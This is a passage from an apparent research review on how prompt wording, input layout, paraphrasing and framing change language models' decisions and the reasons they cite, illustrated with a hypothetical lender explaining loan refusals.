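Before their main experiment on financial advisers and risky prompts, Pawar and colleagues compared 13 formats for requesting ranked reasons. The simplest asked in a neutral tone for a numbered list in plain text. Nine others each changed one thing. Two replaced the numbers with letters or bullets, three made the tone assertive, Socratic or analytical, three asked for headed sections, strict JSON or step-by-step working, and one told the model that someone would evaluate its explanation. The last three combined several changes, and one of these also required the model to choose its factors from a fixed list of names. In the other 12, the model could use any names for its factors.

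Because nine formats differ from the simplest in a single respect, this design could have shown how much tone, list style and layout each change the cited factors. Pawar and colleagues were looking for a reliable format, however, and the results they give are for the fixed list. They compared it with an otherwise matching format that allowed free naming, and measured positional instability, the share of the three positions in the list whose text changes when the model gets the same input again:

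| Task | Free naming | Fixed names |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending an adviser | 0.929 | 0.235 |
| Rating a prompt's risk | 0.858 | 0.240 |

These numbers come from repeating one prompt, so they belong to the repeat baseline and don't measure the effect of rewording it. They also exaggerate how unstable the reasons are under free naming, because the measure counts synonyms as changes. An instability of 0.929 means that the text differed in nearly 2.8 of the three positions on average, but the different wordings may refer to much the same factors.

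Even the lower figures may overstate how much the factors change, because the measure is sensitive to order. If the model swaps its first two factors, two of the three positions change although the factors are the same. An instability of 0.235 means that about 0.7 positions change per list. The model could produce that result by swapping two factors in 35% of repeats or by replacing one in 70%. The lender would want to know which, because a swap leaves the applicant with the same advice.

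Fixed names could also change the reasons themselves. A list shows the model every permitted factor, including some it might not otherwise mention, and rules out everything else. In the loan case, the model might decline because too little income remains after the debt payments. Limited to the five facts, it has to call that "income" or "debts", and either choice leaves out how the two are related. Two wordings could then produce different names for the same reason, which is the problem the list was meant to solve. Adding "income left after debts" would help here, but the lender can't anticipate every combination.

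All 13 formats ask for exactly three reasons, so they can't show how the number requested affects the answer. Pawar and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rank every available factor for 40 inputs from each task, but they used the rankings to study the factors' influence. They don't report whether the top three matched the three that the model cited when asked for only three, though that comparison would be easy to run. If the model has a stable ranking, the two reasons it gives when asked for two should also come first when it is asked for five. If they don't, the number requested has affected which reasons the model puts first.

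Asking for a fixed number of reasons also makes the model give some only to reach that number. One reason might be enough to refuse an applicant with no income, but an instruction to give two makes the model add another. This filler reason could easily vary with the wording because the decision doesn't depend on it. The lender could ask for "up to two" reasons instead, but the lists would then differ in length.

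### Telling the model how to explain itself

An instruction can prescribe a method as well as a format. Pawar and colleagues tried four methods: having the model imagine how its decision would respond to changes, break the decision down before ranking the factors, combine several attempts, or draft a ranking and then criticise and revise it. They checked each ranking against necessity scores, which record how often changing a factor changes the verdict. The effects differed between models and tasks, and none of the methods consistently improved the match. The researchers didn't report whether the methods led the model to cite different factors.

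Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, studied explanations that take the form of edits. Ten Llama and Qwen models labelled a film review as positive or negative, or decided whether one statement follows from another. Each model then had to change as little of the text as possible to flip its own verdict, and then classified the edited text. If the verdict flipped, the edit had affected something the model's decision depended on.

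The models were asked for an edit in three ways. In the baseline, a fresh prompt stated the original verdict and asked for the edit. In the chat-history version, the request came in the same conversation as the verdict. In the rationale-guided version, the model first listed the words that had caused the verdict and then made the edit by changing only those words. The verdict came before any of these requests, so all three versions explain the same verdict, which is uncommon in other studies.

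Asking for the words first brought the edits closer to human annotations. The average share of edits that fell on words human annotators had marked as evidence rose from 0.40 in the baseline to 0.46. These edits also stayed closest to the original text in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this wording makes explanations more convincing but less faithful.

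Their results support only part of that conclusion. The rationale-guided version flipped the verdict more often than the baseline in 11 of the 20 combinations and less often in nine. Its average flip rate was 0.63, slightly better than the baseline's 0.62 but worse than the chat-history version's 0.65. The clearest losses were in the three largest Qwen models, whose flip rates fell below the baseline on both tasks. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the rate on film reviews dropped from 0.94 to 0.83.

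A lower flip rate is also weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems, because the rationale-guided prompt lets the model change only "a minimal set" of the words it listed. An edit may target the right word and still be too small to flip the verdict. The experiment does show that asking a model for reasons can steer it towards the words people would choose without making its edits much better at changing the verdict.

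### Asking for a reason at all

Asking a model for a reason can change its decision. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, offered 20 models pairs of gambles. One choice was between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500. The gamble pays 4,000 on average, so someone who wants only the highest average payoff would take it. Three versions of the prompt asked for the letter of the chosen option alone, with one brief sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. Each model answered each version ten times.

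The effect was larger in conversational models than in reasoning models, which are trained to work through mathematical problems. Adding one sentence of explanation moved most of the conversational models closer to the choices with the highest average payoff. Asking for mathematics often moved them part of the way back. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead moved away from those choices under both requests. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, but two of the open reasoning models shifted noticeably when asked for mathematics.

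The prompts mention the choice before the explanation, but Ge and colleagues didn't test whether the order matters. The request could have an effect in either order, because it is already in the prompt when the model generates the letter. The study covers only three basic pairs of gambles, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for loans.

For the lender, "give a reason" and "show your calculation" are different wordings even if the rest of the prompt is identical. The verdict on some applications might change with the wording, and a comparison of matched-verdict pairs would exclude those applications.

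The prompt can supply the verdict, for example "This application was declined. Explain why." Every rationale would then explain the same verdict, but the model might never have declined the application itself. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that including the correct label in the request improved the quality of rationales. When the label was wrong, the model still argued for it, but its rationale was repetitive and confused and misread the text. Such a request tests how well the model can defend a verdict, which may have little to do with how it would have reached one.

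A better option is to let the model decide first and then ask why in the same conversation, as Kalyvas and colleagues did in their chat-history version. The lender could copy the conversation after the model answers "decline" and vary the wording of the question "why?" across the copies. Running each wording several times would provide the repeat baseline, and no application would need to be set aside. The results would cover only the wording of the request for reasons, because the question that produced the verdict is the same in every copy.

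## Reordering and reformatting the input

The lender can also keep the instruction the same and change how the application is presented. It could reorder the five facts, relabel them, or put them in a table instead of a list, without telling the model anything new about the applicant. Researchers have mostly tested how such changes affect verdicts. One experiment reordered the input and recorded both a choice and a reason each time, but it didn't limit its comparisons to responses with the same choice.

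### What can change while the facts stay the same

Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, wrote loan applications in several layouts. In JSON, one applicant's details begin "age: 32, sex: female". The LIFT layout turns them into a sentence that begins "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan" and gives the loan's length and purpose. Other layouts used bullet points, HTML tables or LaTeX tables.

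A new layout often brings other changes. The LIFT sentence makes the applicant's age and sex its subject, while the bullet points give every fact the same form. Field names can also change. The Ghanaian data in this study had columns called "xperience" and "amnt req", which the researchers corrected for LIFT but not for the other formats, so a difference between LIFT and JSON could come from the names. In the loan example, renaming "time in job" to "job stability" would add a judgement to a plain number. The reasons could also seem to change when they hadn't, if the model copied the field name and the lender counted the two names as different factors.

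Layout also affects which facts a model can connect. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) gave three small models tables of 256 cells and a lookup task like finding Bob's salary in a staff list. They wrote each table both row by row, with the column names at the top, and column by column, with each name beside its values. The models were 42 to 54 percentage points more accurate with the row layout on tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, but 35 to 59 points more accurate with the column layout on tables with 4 rows and 64 columns. When one Qwen model read these wide tables row by row, its answer came from the correct row in 69.0% of prompts but from the correct column in 4.0%.

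A lender who pastes in a wide spreadsheet could therefore get a rationale that refers to the right applicant but cites their savings as their income. The reasons would change because the model misread the application, not because it weighed the facts differently. Five facts are much easier to read than 256 cells, but their order could still matter. In a second test, one model had to find the value that two groups of labelled items shared. With 16 items in each group, its accuracy fell from 33% when each group's items were together to 11% when the groups were fully mixed. A model might likewise be less likely to compare the applicant's debt payments with their income if other facts come between them. This is a guess, because Ma and colleagues tested only lookups, without verdicts or reasons.

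### An experiment that recorded choices and reasons

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. The options were drugs, policies or software, and each had four attributes graded low, medium or high. For policies, these were effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model answered with a letter and one attribute, such as "A. Safety."

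Each pair of options appeared in four variants, which combined two orders of the attributes with two ways of assigning the labels A and B. Each variant ran three times, giving 12 responses per pair. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B. Each ran in two settings, one with little or no reasoning before the answer and one with more.

To infer the driver, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to each setting's choices on 400 pairs per theme, then tested it on another 100. They coded low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, and subtracted option B's level from option A's to get a difference d for each attribute. If p is the probability of choosing A, the regression is:

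log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βd

Each attribute has its own coefficient β, which measures how strongly a difference on that attribute affects the choice. Multiplying β by d gives the attribute's contribution, which is positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B. The driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the predicted option.

The table shows a worked example with two invented policies. Its coefficients roughly follow the proportions that Freedman and Toni report for Qwen3-14B without reasoning, but their paper doesn't give the coefficients themselves, so the overall scale is also invented.

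| Attribute | Option A | Option B | Difference | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | high | medium | +1 | 1.6 | +1.6 |
| Compliance | low | high | −2 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| Safety | medium | medium | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ease of implementation | medium | low | +1 | 0.6 | +0.6 |

With β₀ at zero, the contributions add up to 0.4, so the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%. The regression predicts A, and the driver is effectiveness. Compliance makes the largest contribution, but it favours B, so it can't explain a choice of A.

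Moving safety to the top of the list would change neither the prediction nor its driver, because the regression ignores the order of the attributes. Swapping the labels would reverse every sign, so the regression would predict B, now the label for the policy it predicted before, with the same driver. But the constant β₀ allows for a general preference for option A, which could change the prediction in a close case. Option A always came first in the prompt, so such a preference could be for the letter or the position.

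### How much the answers varied

Comparing the 12 responses to each pair of options two at a time gives 66 comparisons. On average, the chosen option matched in 73.3% of these comparisons and the named attribute in 62.4%.

These figures don't show how often the reason changed when the choice stayed the same, because the 62.4% includes pairs of responses that chose different options. An attribute that favours one policy is an odd reason for choosing the other, so a model that changes its choice should usually change its reason too. The figures also combine the effect of reordering with random variation between runs. Of the 66 pairs, 12 compare repeated runs of an identical prompt and 54 compare different variants, and Freedman and Toni don't report the two kinds separately.

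The averages still imply that at least 15% of the same-choice pairs named different attributes. Agreement on the attribute among these pairs would be highest if responses with different choices never named the same attribute, and it would then be 0.624/0.733, or 85%. Freedman and Toni also ran a version with six attributes, in which two models chose between plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks. By the same calculation, at least 25% of same-choice pairs named different attributes for GPT-5-mini, and at least 29% did for Qwen3-14B.

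The models in this experiment therefore gave a different reason for the same choice fairly often. It is unknown how much of this comes from reordering, because Qwen and Ministral ran at a temperature of 1 and much of it could be variation between runs of the same prompt. Freedman and Toni have published their data, so anyone could check by separating the repeated prompts from the reordered ones and keeping only the responses with matching choices.

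### Whether the named attribute drove the choice

On the test pairs, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. A rule that gave all four attributes equal weight predicted 69.2%, so the models gave some attributes more weight than others. The attribute the models named matched the driver in 61.0% of responses. The lowest rate was 36.8%, for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning on software, and the highest was 85.2%, for GPT-5-mini with more reasoning on policies.

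Some of these mismatches come from errors in the regression. When it predicted the wrong option, the attribute it identified as the driver favoured the option the model had rejected, so the model was unlikely to name it. If none of those responses matched, the match rate among correctly predicted choices would be 61.0/80.4, or 76%.

Even 76% is less impressive than it sounds, because many options are better on only one or two attributes. If every combination of levels were equally likely and the regression predicted every choice, a model that named one of its chosen option's advantages at random would still name the driver at least 59% of the time. But the models were selective about which attributes they named. When Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of its packaging, the models named that attribute in at most 0.3% of responses.

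Mismatches were most common in close cases. For this comparison, Freedman and Toni identified the driver from the option the model actually chose, and measured closeness as the gap between the two largest contributions in that option's favour. In the worked example, that gap is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. The model named something other than the driver in 42.0% of the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps, and in 11.0% of the quarter with the largest. The inferred driver is also least certain in close cases, where a small error in a coefficient can change which attribute contributes most. Two alternative regressions gave the same driver as the main one in 96% and 93% of cases.

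A mismatch could mean that the model named the wrong attribute or that the regression inferred the wrong driver. To find out which was more likely, Freedman and Toni removed attributes from the options, much as Pawar and colleagues changed single factors to calculate necessity scores. They tested 314 mismatches from three of the settings without extended reasoning. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. When they instead set the attribute to medium for both options, the choice changed in 59.6% and 30.6% of cases, respectively.

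Where the regression and the model's stated reason disagreed, the regression was usually the better guide to what affected the choice. The attribute the model named may also have mattered, since removing it changed about a third of the choices, but some choices would have changed on a rerun anyway, and Freedman and Toni don't say how many. So in this experiment, the same attribute may have driven the choice before and after reordering, even if the model named a different one. But the regression doesn't account for the order of the attributes, so it can't show whether reordering also changed how the model weighed them.

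### More repeatable reasons that are no more accurate

Freedman and Toni also asked the same model, in a fresh conversation and without requesting a choice, to score each attribute from 0 to 1 for how decisive it was. They counted each score for or against option A, depending on which option the attribute favoured, and added the scores up to get a choice. They treated the attribute with the highest score, ignoring any on which the options were equal, as the one that mattered most.

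| | Choice and reason together | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses with the same choice | 73.3% | 83.8% |
| Pairs of responses with the same attribute | 62.4% | 68.7% |
| Single responses whose attribute matches the driver | 61.0% | 61.3% |
| Pairs of options whose most common attribute matches the driver | 57.2% | 56.4% |

The scores were more repeatable, but they didn't identify the driver any better. A model that scored effectiveness highest for every pair of policies, for example, would give perfectly repeatable answers but miss the driver whenever compliance or safety decided the choice. Some models seemed to score attributes partly by their general importance. In three of the eight settings, they gave a score above zero to at least 87% of the attributes on which the two options were equal, even though those attributes couldn't have decided the choice.

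Taking the most common choice across the 12 repeated runs raised agreement with the regression from 80.4% to 87.0%, so much of the disagreement about choices was random variation. But the attribute named most often matched the attribute that drove the choice no more often than a single response did. A lender who reorders an application several times and reports the most frequent reason would give applicants more consistent advice, but not necessarily advice about what led to the decision.

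However, the scores weren't always more repeatable. In the hospital version, pairs of Qwen3-14B responses agreed on the top-scoring attribute 54.1% of the time and on the attribute named alongside the choice 61.5% of the time.

### Explaining a recommendation after its history changes

In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the explanations that online shops give for recommending a product. They gave a model a customer's shopping history and a recommended item, and asked it to explain the recommendation. They then changed the history, kept the item the same, and compared the new explanation with the original.

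The model was therefore explaining a fixed item that it hadn't chosen, as it does when a loan prompt supplies the verdict. The explanations don't show whether the model would have recommended the same item from the altered history.

There were five kinds of change, each at five levels of severity. Only shuffling kept the same entries and changed their order. The other four added random products, added products from categories the customer rarely used, replaced some of the history with products from other categories, or deleted details such as ratings. These four alter the facts, so a model might reasonably change its explanation.

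Four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters wrote explanations for 20 invented customers. Zhang and colleagues combined four measures of text similarity into a score that is 1 for identical explanations. The score averaged 0.506 after they shuffled the customer's history and 0.509 after they added random products to it, so reordering the history seemed to change the explanations about as much as adding to it. The 0.003 difference is too small to interpret, because the paper gives the score for missing details as 0.511 in one place and 0.529 in another.

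Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same history twice, so they couldn't measure how much the explanations vary without any shuffling. Shuffling a fifth of the entries gave a score of 0.529, and shuffling all of them gave 0.521. If order caused most of the difference between explanations, the full shuffle should have had a much larger effect. More likely, these models write a fairly different explanation each time, even from an identical history.

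The score is also weak evidence about reasons, because it measures only how similar the texts are. Even the component closest to a list of factors compares keywords, including nouns, product names and adjectives. About 48% of these keywords were shared after shuffling.

Shuffling a shopping history also changes the information in it, because the order shows what the customer did recently. In one example, the original explanation mentioned a "recent trend toward summer clothing and accessories". After shuffling, the model described the customer's overall taste in fashion and didn't mention a trend, which was appropriate because the shuffled history no longer showed one. The five facts in the loan application have no such sequence, so a change of reasons after reordering them would be harder to justify.

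### Credit, hiring and medicine

A limited search found no study in these fields that varies the layout or field order and also records which factors the model cites. The existing studies either record only the verdict or collect reasons without comparing them between layouts.

Azime and colleagues tested ten open models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. The layout of the input affected both accuracy and the gap in treatment between men and women, but no layout was best for every model and dataset. The researchers obtained each verdict by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, so the models wrote no rationales.

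Azime and colleagues did use token attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input affects the output. On the American data, the loan's ID number appeared to strongly influence most decisions. A model is unlikely to cite an ID number as a reason for refusing a loan, so a rationale might never reveal such an influence. But they considered their attribution results inconclusive and didn't use them to compare layouts. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) did collect explanations, by asking for a repayment probability and a brief reason, and used the same prompt templates for every model.

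Hiring studies have found that presentation has large effects on verdicts. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 job candidates and wrote each one's résumé in five ways: with bullet points, in paragraphs, with padding, in more polished prose, and with the kind of errors software makes when extracting text from a file. Six open models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared candidates in pairs to see which scored higher. Changing the presentation altered the result in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model.

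Those rates need careful interpretation because a change from a tie to a narrow lead counts as an altered result, and a fifth of the comparisons were between candidates designed to be equally qualified. Chen and Xiao also don't report scoring the same résumé more than once. For Qwen2.5-7B, extraction errors altered 47.2% of results and padding altered 25.2%. This suggests that the kind of change matters, although the model was one of the weaker ones at identifying the better candidate. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that the order in which a model receives résumés can also affect which candidate it selects. Neither result shows what happens to the reasons when the ranking stays the same.

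*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) tested predictions of appendicitis from notes about children with abdominal pain. The researchers varied the order by swapping the two halves of each note. A language model then rewrote the result to sound more natural, so a changed prediction could come from the order, the new phrasing or a mistake in the rewrite. Of the 31 rewritten notes the researchers checked, 17 had at least one error, such as a missing symptom. The language models that made predictions on their own answered only yes or no. In the researchers' proposed system, a language model extracts the facts from the note, a separate classifier calculates a risk score, and the language model presents the score and the facts in a report.

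At least one study in another field has compared explanations across prompt formats, though it compared their quality rather than their content. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) applied two of the formatting changes that Sclar and colleagues devised to prompts asking why an automated agent behaved as it did. A second model's rankings of the explanations hardly changed.

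The lender could fill this gap with a small experiment. Five orders are enough to put each of the five facts in every position once. Running each order five times gives 25 responses per application, which form 50 pairs with the same order and 250 with different orders. The lender can calculate the excess shift from the pairs with matching verdicts, and check whether the model cites a fact more often when it comes first. Rotating the list would keep most neighbouring facts together, so some orders should separate the debt payments from the income. The lender should test the table and the prose version separately, with the field names and their order unchanged, or it will be unclear which change affected the reasons.

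## Paraphrasing the case

The lender could keep the instruction and layout the same and reword only the facts. A light rewrite swaps words or rearranges a sentence, so that "the applicant missed two payments last year" becomes "last year, the applicant failed to make two payments". A heavier one changes the speaker or the emphasis. "I fell behind twice last year" is in the applicant's own voice. If payments are due monthly, "the applicant made ten of last year's twelve payments" presents the same record as a success.

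If the model changes its reasons after a synonym swap, nothing about the applicant can explain the change. A change of speaker can matter, because a loan officer might trust a bank statement more than an applicant's word. A model that stops citing the savings when only the applicant vouches for them may therefore be responding to a real difference. Changes in emphasis are harder to classify. "Made ten of twelve payments" and "missed two of twelve payments" describe the same record, but a writer who chooses the first may be hinting that the record is good.

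### Different steps to the same answer

Experiments with rewritten cases mostly compare verdicts. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing reasons by studying the step-by-step reasoning that models write when given the same question in different languages. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice academic questions (MMLU-ProX), yes-or-no questions that need everyday knowledge (StrategyQA) and science calculations (SciBench). Each problem appeared in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, giving 21 language pairs.

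The researchers compared two responses only if both gave the verified correct answer. So if the answer counts as the verdict, the two responses in every comparison have the same verdict.

Three measures, all based on embeddings, compare the responses. Whole-response similarity compares a single embedding of each complete response. Step content compares each step with its closest match in the other response, wherever that match occurs. Step order measures whether the matches for each pair of steps come in the same order, with a score of 1 for identical order and −1 for reversed order.

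To calculate step content, a program splits both responses into steps and scores every possible pairing of steps by how well their sentences match. It rescales the sentence scores for each pair of languages, so that 0 is typical of unrelated sentences and 1 is typical of a sentence and its translation. P is the average best match for the steps of one response, and R is the average best match for the steps of the other. The score is:

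S = 2PR / (P + R)

The two loan rationales can serve as an example, with invented similarities:

| | Wording B: short time in job | Wording B: missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Wording A: missed payments | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Wording A: debt | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The best matches for wording A's steps score 0.9 and 0.4, so P is 0.65. Those for wording B's steps score 0.3 and 0.9, so R is 0.60 and S is 0.62. The overlap in cited factors is 0.33. Step content scores higher because the debt gets partial credit for resembling the missed payments, although an applicant would act on the two differently.

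The measure can also be too low when two responses cite the same factor in different ways. For example, one might calculate that debt payments take 37.5% of income while the other simply calls the debt high. Reasoning steps also aren't the same as cited factors, because they include calculations, restated facts and conclusions. On average, the last English step was the least similar part of the responses, even though both had reached the same answer by then.

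Across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, whole-response similarity averaged between 0.770 and 0.857, step content between 0.502 and 0.629, and step order between 0.307 and 0.470. Whole responses and steps were compared using different embedding models, so the size of the gap means little and rankings are a fairer comparison. Of the quarter of pairs with the most similar whole responses, 52.1% to 67.3% were outside the top quarter for step content, compared with 75% if the two measures were unrelated. Whole-response similarity is therefore only a little better than chance at finding the pairs with the most similar steps.

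Human ratings matched step content more closely than whole-response similarity. Bilingual annotators judged whether pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 responses used the same reasoning, for 60 English–Chinese pairs and 60 English–Spanish pairs. Their ratings correlated with step content at 0.37 for English–Chinese and 0.44 for English–Spanish, and with whole-response similarity at −0.07 and 0.03. When step content was low, the English–Chinese annotators mostly noted missing reasoning or steps that were divided or ordered differently, and seldom noted only a difference in wording. Sun and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 the annotators' instructions and an initial set of 60 English–Chinese pairs. It followed the human ratings less closely than step content did, and never classified a pair as substantially different. A lender who asks a model whether two rationales give the same reasons could therefore miss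 large changes.

### Paraphrases within English

Translation changes much more than a paraphrase does, so Sun and colleagues added a control in English. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to rewrite about 100 questions from each benchmark, keeping the meaning and every number but sharing as little wording with the original as possible. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 then answered the rewritten questions at temperature zero. After the same filtering for correct answers, 337 comparisons remained between the response to the original English question and the response to its paraphrase.

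| Benchmark | Model | Step content, English paraphrase | Step content, translations | Top quarter for whole response but not for steps, English paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX | GPT-OSS | 0.658 | 0.534 | 43.8% |
| MMLU-ProX | DeepSeek | 0.609 | 0.543 | 52.9% |
| SciBench | GPT-OSS | 0.695 | 0.562 | 45.5% |
| SciBench | DeepSeek | 0.591 | 0.509 | 41.7% |
| StrategyQA | GPT-OSS | 0.615 | 0.575 | 60.0% |
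| StrategyQA | DeepSeek | 0.608 | 0.507 | 41.2% |

The paraphrase produced steps closer to the original than translations did in all six combinations and on 272 of the 337 questions. The average advantage was 0.090, with a 95% interval of 0.077 to 0.103. Step order was also more consistent with the paraphrase in every combination. The rescaling slightly favoured English in most of them, by up to 0.024, but subtracting this bias still left an advantage of 0.046 to 0.124.

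Whole-response similarity overstated agreement here too. It averaged between 0.897 and 0.929 for the English pairs, but 41.2% to 60.0% of the pairs with the highest whole-response similarity were outside the top quarter for step content. Comparing rationales only as whole texts would probably make paraphrasing seem to have little effect on them.

Sun and colleagues didn't rerun the original English prompt, so some or all of the gap between 0.6 or 0.7 and a perfect score could come from ordinary variation between runs rather than from paraphrasing. Such variation can occur even at temperature zero. The paraphrased questions also came with an added instruction to answer in English, to match the instructions given with the translations. The control shows that paraphrasing changes reasoning less than translation does, but it can't be used to measure how much paraphrasing shifts reasoning beyond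 ordinary variation.

Keeping only correct answers probably makes the reasoning look more stable as well. Among correct English–Chinese and English–Spanish pairs, average step content was 0.579 for questions the model answered correctly in all seven languages and 0.526 for those it answered correctly in only two. Harder questions produced more varied reasoning, and the filter removes them most often.

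### Changing who tells the story

The largest of these experiments on point of view concerns moral disputes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged the posts. They could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or answer that more information was needed, and they explained each verdict in one paragraph.

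Gemini 2.5 Flash edited the posts in several ways, and the researchers compared each new verdict with the most common verdict from three runs on the original post.

| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Change a trivial detail | 6.9% |
| Remove one sentence | 7.9% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| Retell in the first person, without the forum's vocabulary | 21.3% |
| Retell in the third person | 27.3% |

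The three small edits changed 7.5% of verdicts on average, and the two retellings changed 24.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva classify the small edits as surface changes, but none is a strict paraphrase, because each adds, removes or alters something. In one of their examples, the edit deleted a sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and at least three models changed their verdicts.

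They conclude that the small edits had little effect beyond noise, because 8.3% of the original posts didn't get the same verdict in all three runs. But that figure overstates the noise to expect in the edited posts, because it counts a post if any one of three runs differs, whereas each edited post was run only once. If only two verdicts are likely for a post, a new run would differ from the most common verdict of three earlier runs in roughly 3% to 6% of cases, about a third to two thirds of the 8.3%. The small edits may therefore have changed a few verdicts in every hundred. The effect is clearer for GPT-4.1, since 7.3% of its verdicts changed after these edits but only 3.9% of the original posts got mixed verdicts.

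The retellings had a much larger effect, but their prompt was also different. For the original posts, the models chose among the forum's own labels, such as "Not the Asshole". For the retold versions, the prompt called the case an ethical dilemma and offered labels such as "Main_At_Fault". The 24.3% therefore reflects the combined effect of a new narrator, the loss of the forum's vocabulary, a reworded instruction and new names for the verdicts. Retelling can also alter a fact. In a printed example about a borrowed chair, the narrator's ex becomes "their partner".

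A separate test by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, which used 100 original posts and changed only how they asked for the verdict, suggests that the request could matter a great deal. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system message, a separate part of the prompt for standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Sending the post with no instructions changed 55.0%, though this includes errors by the model that sorted the free-form replies into verdicts. That model agreed with two human raters on only 47.5% and 55.9% of replies.

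These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 7.5% for small edits. This test used a sample in which the four main verdicts were equally common, whereas 55.6% of verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party. That verdict was the most stable, so the balanced sample contains a larger share of cases whose verdicts change easily.

### What happened to the explanations

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the tone of the explanations by counting confident words, such as "clearly", subtracting hedges, such as "perhaps", and dividing by length. Retelling the case in the third person raised this score by 0.082 per 100 words, and retelling it in the first person raised it by 0.048. When the narrator added some self-criticism, the score fell by 0.014 to 0.046.

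The shift after retelling is small in absolute terms, though they describe it as substantial. The explanations average about 90 words, so an increase of 0.082 amounts to one extra confident word, or one fewer hedge, in about 13 explanations. Tone is also separate from the factors an explanation cites. For example, "She clearly ignored his request" and "she seems to have ignored his request" give the same reason.

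The researchers compared each explanation with the original explanation for the same post, and they don't report limiting the comparison to cases where the verdict stayed the same. Nearly a quarter of verdicts changed after a retelling, and a model may write more or less confidently just because it now blames someone else.

A model's reasons can change along with its verdict. In one example, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which has made her anxious before, and asks whether he was wrong. Three of the four models blamed no one. Gemini then replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models blamed him. Claude described him as "paternalistic", and DeepSeek objected that he hadn't respected her autonomy. These reasons are new, but they support a new verdict, and the edit had replaced his doubt with self-defence, which may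 be evidence about him.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva argue that explanations of this kind are rationalisations shaped by the verdict. Testing that would require examining the reasons given when the verdict doesn't change. Their experiment produced the material for such a test, since about 113,000 of the edited posts kept their original verdict, each with a paragraph of reasons.

### Stating a chance as a gain or a loss

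A paraphrase can change the emphasis of a case while keeping its numbers equivalent. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, and described the same odds as either a chance of success or a chance of not succeeding. Seven models, run at temperature zero, answered yes, no or uncertain to the proposed action.

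The answer differed between the two versions in 32.4% of comparisons, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often, at 63.3%, and the other six models ranged from 21.6% to 33.4%. In a smaller test with three models, the two versions also disagreed more often than repeated runs of the same version did.

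If a lender allows only "approve" or "decline", such rewording might change few verdicts, because there is no middle option to move into. The rationale could shift instead. Three annotators, who didn't know which version a response came from, rated 140 pairs of responses on how risky they made the action sound. The average was 3.24 out of 5 when the prompt gave the chance of success and 3.51 when it gave the chance of failure. However, Zhang and colleagues included pairs with different answers, and the ratings measure the impression a response gives, not the facts it cites. Two rationales that both cite the missed payments could get different ratings because one makes them sound more alarming.

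### When framing moves a decision

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested stronger changes of emphasis in moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They made the model choose between two options, then reframed the case in favour of the one it had rejected.

They did this in three ways. The first was to retell the scenario to appeal to different values, so that a post with a harmful ideology became "a contested idea raising an open debate". The second was to give the rejected option short-term consequences and the preferred one long-term consequences. The third was to describe the rejected option more vividly. For comparison, they also wrote paraphrases with no intended slant. The ranges below cover Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

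| Framing | Choices changed by framing | Choices changed by plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% |
| Time | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% |
| Vividness | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% |

The study's headline figure is that framing changed 28.6% of choices. Plain paraphrases changed about 18%, averaged over the same models and framings, so perhaps ten percentage points of the 28.6% are due to framing. Vivid descriptions had no more effect than ordinary rewording.

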